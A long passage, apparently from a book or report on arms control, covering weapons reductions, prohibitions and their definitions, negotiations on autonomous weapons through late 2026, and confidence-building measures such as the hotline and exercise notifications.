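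Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk 41. A Pentagon spokesman told The Moscow Times (2019) that the system differed from the one in Romania. The test did not violate the treaty, which had already ended, but it made the Russian complaint about the launcher harder to dismiss.

The American charge still looks stronger to most outside specialists, and Perkovich says plainly that Russia cheated. But a violation does not oblige the other side to leave. When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, he also cited China's intermediate-range missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes. China had never joined the treaty, and its missiles were probably much of the reason the United States withdrew, although the legal grounds were Russia's 9M729.

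Both countries have since brought this class of missile back. In August 2025, Russia ended its conditional promise not to deploy such missiles, citing, among other things, that the United States had sent its Typhon launcher to the Philippines and Australia (Liang's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025)). NATO had never believed the promise, because it held that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia has also fired a new missile of this range, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. In September 2026, its foreign ministry said that American missile deployments in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability (Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026)).

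### Chemical weapon stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons stocks and destroy them. They must convert the chemicals, in an essentially irreversible way, into something useless for weapons, and must not dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

The schedule required a state to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. The members could extend the final deadline to as late as April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 metric tons and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the world total. Both missed the extended deadline, and Russia finished in September 2017.

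The United States destroyed its last chemical munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. This was eleven years after the extended deadline but before a later target of 30 September 2023 (Israel National News). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons in total (OPCW, 2023).

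The American delay had mundane causes. Many of the weapons were old, and some leaked. Congress forbade moving them across state lines, so each storage site needed its own destruction plant. People living near several sites fought the incinerators. Other governments complained about the missed deadlines but mostly tolerated them. They could see from the inspectors' reports that the stockpile was shrinking, which made it easier to distinguish delay from cheating.

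The total covers only declared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons, but investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, and the OPCW never accepted its declaration as complete. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone used a Soviet-developed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Inspectors had verified the destruction, but they had no comparable way to verify that Russia had declared everything.

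### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. By July 1992 the United States had withdrawn its weapons and the Soviet weapons in the other republics had been moved to Russia, but destroying the warheads took years longer.

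| | INF Treaty | Chemical stocks | 1991 initiatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Itemized lists, checked on site | Declarations, checked on site | None exchanged |
| Schedule | 18 months and three years, both met | Ten years, then fifteen, missed by the two largest owners | No agreed deadline |
| Meaning of "destroyed" | Written procedure for each type | Irreversible conversion | Left to each government |
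| Proof | Inspectors at the eliminations | Inspectors at the destruction plants | Each side's own statements |

The speed of the initiatives mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union was three months from dissolving and had warheads scattered across several republics that were about to become independent. The INF talks had taken six years, and a treaty on tactical weapons negotiated at that pace would have come too late to be useful.

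But nobody outside Moscow knew how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had. Outside estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000. Even if inspectors had watched the destruction of 10,000, the number left could have been from 2,000 to more than 10,000. American officials complained in the 2000s that Russia had not finished what it promised for its ground forces, but without an agreed starting count, neither side could prove its case. Even now, the high end of the American estimate of Russia's shorter-range stockpile is twice the low end.

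EUNPDC eLearning attributes the cuts in part to American commanders' view that tactical nuclear weapons got in the way of conventional operations. Unilateral reductions are easiest when a state no longer values what it is giving up. The course also notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a state is showing restraint or simply lacks the money or technology.

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before disclosing that it had them. Inspectors arrived afterwards, so they had to use records of how much enriched uranium its plant had produced to check that the material was all accounted for. This method worked because the government opened its files and the programme had been small.

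### What destruction leaves behind

Destroying missiles does not remove a country's ability to make more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the INF Treaty let both sides reuse the warheads on weapons it did not cover, and the United States turned its Pershing II warheads into bombs. The United States also kept the design of its ground-launched cruise missile, a land version of the Navy's Tomahawk, which remained legal at sea. It destroyed all 443 of the land missiles but still had the Tomahawk, which is a large part of why it could carry out the 2019 test so soon.

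Fielding a missile force takes much longer than testing a missile. The US Typhon launcher, which can fire the Tomahawk from land, was first sent abroad in 2024, five years after the INF Treaty ended. Destroying missiles therefore mostly delays rearmament and gives rivals a chance to notice new production before many missiles are built. The length of the delay depends on what else the state keeps making. Russia kept its workforce and tools because the Votkinsk plant never stopped building missiles.

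Chemical weapons are easier to recreate on a small scale. German chemists first made sarin in the 1930s, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had no state stockpile to draw on, made enough to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The OPCW now has preventing the return of chemical weapons as one of its main tasks, which it does partly by inspecting the chemical industry.

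### Stocks that nobody can count

All these reductions depended on weapons being separate objects. Each missile was in one place, took months to replace, and added to the force's capability. Software has none of these properties. A government could delete an attack program in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive. A schedule of reductions would also make little sense, because destroying half the copies removes none of the capability. Perkovich concludes that states cannot verifiably limit the means of attacking command and communication systems through computer networks, and can at most agree not to attack certain targets.

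An attack program that depends on a secret flaw in widely used software is a partial exception. If a government reports the flaw to the manufacturer and users install the repair, every copy of the program stops working on their machines, and nobody has to count the copies. But the government's rivals still can't tell how many other flaws it has kept secret.

Know-how is even harder to reduce because people carry it in their memory. After the Soviet collapse, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The scientists kept their weapons skills, but the paid work made them less likely to sell those skills abroad.

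Reductions can affect know-how or software only through the physical things needed to use them, such as a production plant, a stock of material or a large number of computers. Someone still has to count those things first, so some proposals for limiting AI begin by gathering the chips at declared sites.

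## Prohibitions: what may not be held or done at all

A prohibition sets the permitted level at zero. That removes most of the need for counting rules, but negotiators have to specify exactly which object or act the treaty forbids. The forbidden act is usually having a weapon, using it, testing it or putting it in a particular place.

| Act the treaty forbids | Treaty | What members may still do |
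| --- | --- | --- |
| Possession | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Keep small amounts of dangerous germs to develop vaccines |
| Use | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Make and store poison gas |
| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Test nuclear weapons underground |
| Placement | Seabed Treaty (1971) | Sail nuclear-armed submarines over the same seabed |

Military activity often moves into whatever a ban leaves out. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests there and exploded more than a thousand devices. The treaty ended the radioactive fallout from their tests, which had alarmed the public, but did little to slow the development of warheads. A 1996 treaty would ban every nuclear test explosion, but it has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including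 the United States and China, have not. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty's rule against nuclear weapons in orbit ban weapons from a location but do not ban the weapons themselves. The US government read the Seabed Treaty as allowing a missile submarine to rest on the bottom.

A ban on possession can have gaps too. The main article of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring germ weapons but does not mention using them. The negotiators relied on the Geneva Protocol to prohibit use.

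### Stockpiles under a ban on use

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but does not require states to destroy any they hold. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also attached the condition that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

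This condition turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Such a promise is much more credible if each side can answer a gas attack with gas, so governments could defend their stockpiles as a way of enforcing the ban. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 and did not violate the protocol by building up most of the 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons that Russia later declared and destroyed.

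The main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and did not use them against one another on the battlefield. But Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered people with gas in its camps. None of these victims could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

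Morrow argues that the treaty still adds to deterrence because it helps enemies agree in advance on what counts as a violation, which they can hardly negotiate once they are fighting. But a ban on use alone is fragile, because states can keep the shells in their depots. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed this gap by banning possession as well as use, "under any circumstances", and it allows no reservations, so a member attacked with gas may not reply with gas.

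### Where to draw the line

Chlorine is a good test for a definition of a banned weapon. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and factories use it to make plastics. But on 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French trenches.

An international declaration of 1899 had already banned asphyxiating gas, but only in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the German attack was technically allowable because the gas came from canisters. The 1899 declaration did not cover canisters, but a separate rule of the same period banned poison in general, so the attack was less clearly legal than the declaration alone would suggest.

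A treaty could instead list the forbidden substances. A list is easy to apply because a laboratory can test whether a sample contains a listed substance. But listing chlorine would put waterworks that use it in breach of the treaty, and leaving it off would let armies fill shells with it. Negotiators could allow chlorine up to some quantity, but the Ypres cloud took only about as much as two railway tank cars hold, and an ordinary chemical plant handles far more. Lists also go out of date when a chemist alters a molecule slightly.

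The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions use a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans substances or tools by their intended purpose instead of by a fixed list. Under the chemical convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The biological convention has a similar test for germs and toxins. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but loading that chlorine into a shell is illegal. A waterworks that held ten years' supply and a shell-filling machine would also raise suspicion about what the chlorine was for.

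The criterion covers chemicals that nobody had thought of when the convention was written. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, were already illegal as weapons before they were added to the convention's lists in 2020.

A criterion based on purpose is hard to verify because inspectors can't observe purpose and have to infer it from quantities, equipment, munitions and records. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore combines the criterion with three lists, called schedules. The criterion determines what is illegal, while the schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and which plants inspectors routinely visit. Chlorine is not on any schedule, and Syria could lawfully own it after giving up its declared weapons. Syrian helicopters then dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns. Investigators could call this a violation under the criterion,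 but routine inspections would not have warned them beforehand.

A purpose test can also produce odd results. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, which Scharre and Lamberth call perverse. The ban has a reasonable defense, because soldiers who see a cloud coming cannot tell at once whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and they may retaliate with something worse.

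Other treaties go by what the manufacturer designed the weapon to do, as the ban on blinding lasers does. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers mines that a person sets off. It does not cover mines designed for vehicles, even ones with a device that explodes when someone tries to lift them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter small bombs, but a weapon falls outside its definition if it meets five conditions:

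- It contains fewer than ten bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each can also deactivate itself.

Australia insisted that the treaty define cluster munitions in a way that would let it keep a German artillery shell with two anti-tank bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth think this drafting was clever because the treaty appears to ban all cluster munitions, which carries more moral force than banning some, and the exceptions are in the definition, where few people look.

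### Zero as the clearest limit, and the hardest to secure

The main argument for zero is that everyone can recognise it. In Schelling's example, two armies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A ban also makes violations easier to prove. Suppose Norland and Sudland agree to have no Lampreys, and a fishing boat photographs one at sea. The photograph proves that someone has broken the treaty, whereas under a ceiling of 80, proving a violation would also require counting the rest of the fleet.

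The argument against a limit of zero is that a small violation matters more when nobody else has the weapon, as with the ten Lampreys that Norland hid. A state bound by a high cap would need to hide hundreds of warheads to gain much, but under a ban it would need only a few. Small violations are also harder to find. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings where it could hide a warhead, and inspectors search 500 of them at random, or 5 percent. If the country hides 200 warheads in separate buildings, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one (the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰). With 20 warheads in separate buildings, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If all 20 are in one building, it drops to 5 percent.

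Supporters of nuclear abolition reply that other countries would keep the ability to rebuild their arsenals, so a country that cheated would have an advantage for only a few months. Schelling argued in 2009 that this ability would itself be dangerous, because in any serious crisis the former nuclear powers would race to rebuild, and the first to finish would be tempted to strike before the others caught up.

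How well a total ban works depends on how much a few hidden weapons can do. A government that hides 10,000 landmines gains very little, so a ban works well for mines. It works badly for nuclear weapons, because even a few matter a great deal. More than seventy states, none of them nuclear-armed, have joined a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. Biological weapons pose a different problem, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from a single vial. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it secretly ran a germ weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees until the early 1990s. The convention had no inspectors, and a later attempt to add them failed.

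### Which bans lasted

Scharre and Lamberth's survey runs from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions convention. For each rule, they record the type of restriction and whether it succeeded, meaning that it restrained what states did. Grouped together, the entries on prohibitions and restrictions on use show a fairly clear pattern.

| Type of rule | Entries | How Scharre and Lamberth rate them |
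| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on placing weapons somewhere | 4 | All successful |
| Ban on development, production, stockpiling and use | 4 | All generally successful, with some exceptions |
| Ban on use | 16 | 9 wholly or largely successful, 4 failed or short-lived, 3 unknown |
| Rules on how armies may use a weapon | 3 | 2 failed, 1 mixed |

Their explanation has two parts. The first is desirability, or how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. States have mostly given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. The second is feasibility. A limit works better if it is clear, if armies can keep to it, if each side can see whether the other complies, and if only a few states need to agree. Whether the limit is legally binding seems to matter little.

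Most of the failures in the last row involved rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In 1940 Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities until German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Armed forces are less likely to break a ban on gas by accident than a rule about which targets they may bomb.

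The survey's evidence is less conclusive than the table suggests. The four successful bans on placement cover Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and nuclear weapons in space, and the survey acknowledges that the military value was low in such cases. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the bans restrained states or whether states had little interest in placing weapons there anyway. The rating for cluster munitions also seems generous, since Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia never joined the convention and kept using the weapons, and Lithuania left it in March 2025.

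The informative bans are those on weapons that armies would find useful. Gas is useful because even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict vision, make breathing hard and spoil soldiers' aim. Most states have still kept the ban on it. Antipersonnel mines are also useful, but states' record of keeping the ban on them is getting worse.

### The mine ban loses members

By 2022, 164 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its members had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth suspected that after the Cold War, many governments felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. They also noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving as early as 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea.

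In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and after the required six months, the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

A member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine could not withdraw in this way. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other members objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension.

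The governments that left argued that mines slow an attacker on a long border while reinforcements arrive, as Russian minefields had slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Russia, their most likely enemy, was not bound, so their own restraint got them none in return. Campaigners against mines answered that most victims are civilians, that mines go on killing for decades, and that each departure makes the next one easier. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and now has to acquire new ones if it wants them.

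Norway also has a land border with Russia, and it decided to stay in the treaty. A renewed military need therefore doesn't always lead a member to leave, but it did for five of the members most exposed to attack. More than 160 states remain. Most of them face no comparable threat, so the number of members is a poor guide to how well the ban restrains armies that want mines.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

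An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let the experts write rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

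Experts took years to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission, the Russian Federation complained that the lack of an agreed definition complicated the whole subject. The experts adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together", even if only one part of the set is a weapon. The set must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the person operating it.

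An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains how the change could widen what counts as a component. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without that data. Under the new wording, the station might count as a component because it operates together with the battery. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say beforehand what "the system" is.

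China defines the systems it would ban much more narrowly. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, lists five traits in a Chinese paper of 2022, all of which a weapon must have at once:

- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
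- It evolves in ways its makers do not control.

An operator might send a drone to patrol a ten-kilometre square, where it looks for armoured vehicles by itself and attacks the first one it recognises. The operator can recall it until then. This drone fits the definition of September 2026, but China's ban would not cover it, because a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned and this one can be recalled. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that met all five, so such a ban would require its members to give up almost nothing.

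### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach that bans some and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has the most developed version. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, and those that target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to certain types of target, restrict the duration, area and scale of their operations, keep them away from civilians, and require a human supervisor who can step in and switch them off.

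Under this scheme, the imagined drone would fall in the second tier as long as it hunted tanks. If its owner reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers, it would move into the first tier and become illegal.

The experts' drafts used the two-tier structure but put much less in the first tier. The December 2025 draft forbids autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. That law already forbids all of this. The draft adds a duty not to make, acquire or stockpile such weapons, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. But each state would judge for itself whether its own weapons could comply.

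ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and had dropped a rule that would have limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under that rule, a drone could not have attacked a civilian bus that had carried troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

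The record that Scharre and Lamberth compiled gives reason to worry about the second tier, because its limits on area, duration and type of target resemble the old rules for submarines and bombers, which collapsed in wartime. A ban on machines that target people would be simpler, closer to "no gas", but the July draft left it out.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The United States argues that no new treaty on autonomous weapons is needed. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), its delegates hold that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would put armies that follow them at a disadvantage against enemies that don't, and that commanders remain accountable whatever the weapon does. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the mission. In March 2026 the delegation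 rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

The flexibility has some merit, since a system that shoots down incoming drones has seconds to act and, at sea, poses little risk to bystanders. But "appropriate" can mean very little. According to the same article, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each. A person approved every strike, so the strikes would have formally met a rule requiring human judgment.

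Russia also considers existing law sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports Russia's view that humans must stay responsible for lethal force but that each state decides how. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could spare civilians because they are precise and do not get tired. The article responds with figures from Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. These figures don't really test Russia's claim, because a human pilot steers most such drones, but they do show that human control does not protect civilians from a pilot who means to hit them.

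China says it would accept a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe". In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for urgent work towards rules on these weapons. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) attributes the great powers' reluctance to geopolitical rivalry and the wish to keep a military advantage.

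Their opposition matters because the convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

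The members met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)).

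The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the members have a deadline for developing rules and an agreed text to start from. But no government has accepted any limit yet, and the same states can block the result in 2028.

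Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. The mine ban set a precedent. When the convention's members could agree only on weak rules for mines, Canada invited willing states in October 1996 to write their own treaty, and they signed it 14 months later. Governments could use the same approach to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, and a member with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty might eventually face the choice that Finland faced over mines.

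## Confidence-building measures: sharing information without limiting forces

Suppose Norland and Sudland have agreed to a cap of 80 Lampreys each, and Sudland's satellites show that 60 of Norland's boats have left port. Norland is well within the cap, but the cap doesn't help Sudland tell whether Norland is holding an exercise or about to attack. Sudland could lose its fleet in port if it wrongly assumes an exercise, or start a war if it wrongly assumes an attack.

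Confidence-building measures address this problem of misreading a rival. Most belong to one of five types.

| Type | Real example | What Norland might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication line | Hotline (1963) | Answer when Sudland calls to ask where the boats are |
| Notification | American-Soviet agreement to announce long-range missile launches (1988) | Announce the exercise in advance |
| Observation | Stockholm Document (1986) | Invite Sudland's officers to watch it |
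| Data exchange | Annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention | Report each year how many boats it has and where |
| Rules of conduct | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Keep its boats from making mock attacks |

All five measures work best against honest mistakes. If Norland means to attack, it can announce an exercise as cover, much as the Warsaw Pact used exercises around Czechoslovakia in 1968 to prepare its invasion. Observers at the exercise make that lie harder to sustain.

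Even an accurate launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the people who might mistake the launch for an attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks before, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

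### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington from the American embassy in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. To save time, the Soviet government broadcast some of its later proposals on the radio.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. The link was a teleprinter, not the red telephone shown in films. Its cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. A written message leaves a copy to study and lets a leader talk to advisers before replying. The machines encrypted messages with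 random tapes that the operators used only once, so neither side learned anything about the other's codes.

The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Leaders can therefore use a hotline to threaten as well as to reassure, though a written threat is hard to misunderstand.

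A crisis hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage speeding. They think the United States would patrol more boldly near China's coast if it could count on a phone call to contain the crisis after a collision. The objection has some force when one side does most of the patrolling, but China still has to weigh it against the danger that a collision would escalate if the two sides didn't talk.

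### Rules for warships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships routinely followed, blocked and threatened each other. In May 1967, in the Sea of Japan, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier in the Norwegian Sea. Any of these accidents could have led a captain to think he was under attack.

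The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT I. Its main rules are simple:

- Ships that shadow the other side's ships must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
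- Crews may not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge.
- Pilots may not fly mock attacks or aerobatics over ships, or drop objects near them.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the agreement doesn't contain one. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but captains would also have known exactly how close they could legally come. The agreement relies instead on seamanship and a yearly meeting where officers from both navies review the year's complaints in private. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped.

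Dangerous encounters became less common, and the two fleets avoided a collision even in October 1973, when many of their ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war. However, the agreement doesn't settle legal disputes. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The agreement covers only the high seas.

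### Notice of exercises in Europe

A large army exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion. The Stockholm Document of September 1986, which bound the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, was meant to make the two easier to tell apart. It applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, and larger military activities carried greater duties.

| Size of exercise | What the host had to do |
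| --- | --- |
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify all members at least 42 days ahead |
| At least 17,000 troops | Also invite observers from all members |
| More than 40,000 troops | Not hold it unless it was on a calendar sent out by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Not hold it unless the host had announced it by 15 November two years before |

The thresholds for amphibious landings and parachute drops were lower, at 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers. The notice had to give the exercise's purpose, dates, area and forces. Each member could send two observers, and the host had to brief them and take them to see the troops. A government that doubted another's account could demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse.

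Suppose Norland and Sudland must follow these rules, and Norland wants to train 36,000 troops near the border without telling anyone. It schedules three exercises for the same week, each with its own name and commander, 12,000 troops and 290 tanks. The Stockholm rules apply to activities under "a single operational command", so each exercise counts separately and falls 1,000 troops and 10 tanks short of the threshold. Sudland sees 36,000 troops and 870 tanks and receives no notice. Norland could also call a surprise alert, because the rules don't require advance notice of an exercise if the troops taking part weren't told in advance either.

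The Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm Document, lowered the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000 troops. In September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise *Zapad*. Outside estimates ranged from about 45,000 to 100,000 because they included simultaneous exercises that Russia treated as separate.

A lower threshold would not have solved the problem, since a state can always split an exercise into smaller pieces. But neighbours can still learn from evasion. A government that declares 12,700 troops while satellites show several times as many makes its neighbours more suspicious. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document and asked Russia to explain the troops near Ukraine's border. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 13 February that Russia had not answered, and Russia invaded eleven days later. The request couldn't stop the invasion,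 which American intelligence had already predicted, but Russia's failure to answer was at least consistent with that prediction.

### Whether these measures are limits

Confidence-building measures are arguably not limits, because they leave capabilities untouched. Norland could install a hotline, announce its exercises and report its holdings every year while doubling its fleet. The measures would give a state that fears being overtaken only accurate information about how far it is falling behind.

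Rules of conduct are limits on behaviour rather than weapons. A Soviet captain who aimed his guns at an American ship in 1973 would have broken an agreement between the two navies, but in 1971 he would not have. The Stockholm Document's last two thresholds also restricted behaviour. Under them, no member could call up 50,000 troops for a spring exercise to frighten a neighbour unless it had put the exercise on the calendar the previous November.

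Rules of conduct limit behaviour, but hotlines and data exchanges are not limits in any useful sense. Notification requirements fall in between, because having to announce an exercise does not reduce its size but does remove surprise, which matters more than size for some military purposes.

### Annual returns on biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and expanded the exchange in 1991. Each member is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and any past weapons programme. The convention has no inspectors, so these reports are the only regular account of what its members do.

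Fewer than a fifth of the members filed a return in the first round, in 1987, and the share didn't pass half until the early 2020s. In 2023, somewhat under three-fifths of the about 185 members filed. The duty to file is political, and there is no penalty for missing a return. Some governments that don't file have little to report and few officials to fill in the forms, so a missing return is weak evidence of a secret programme.

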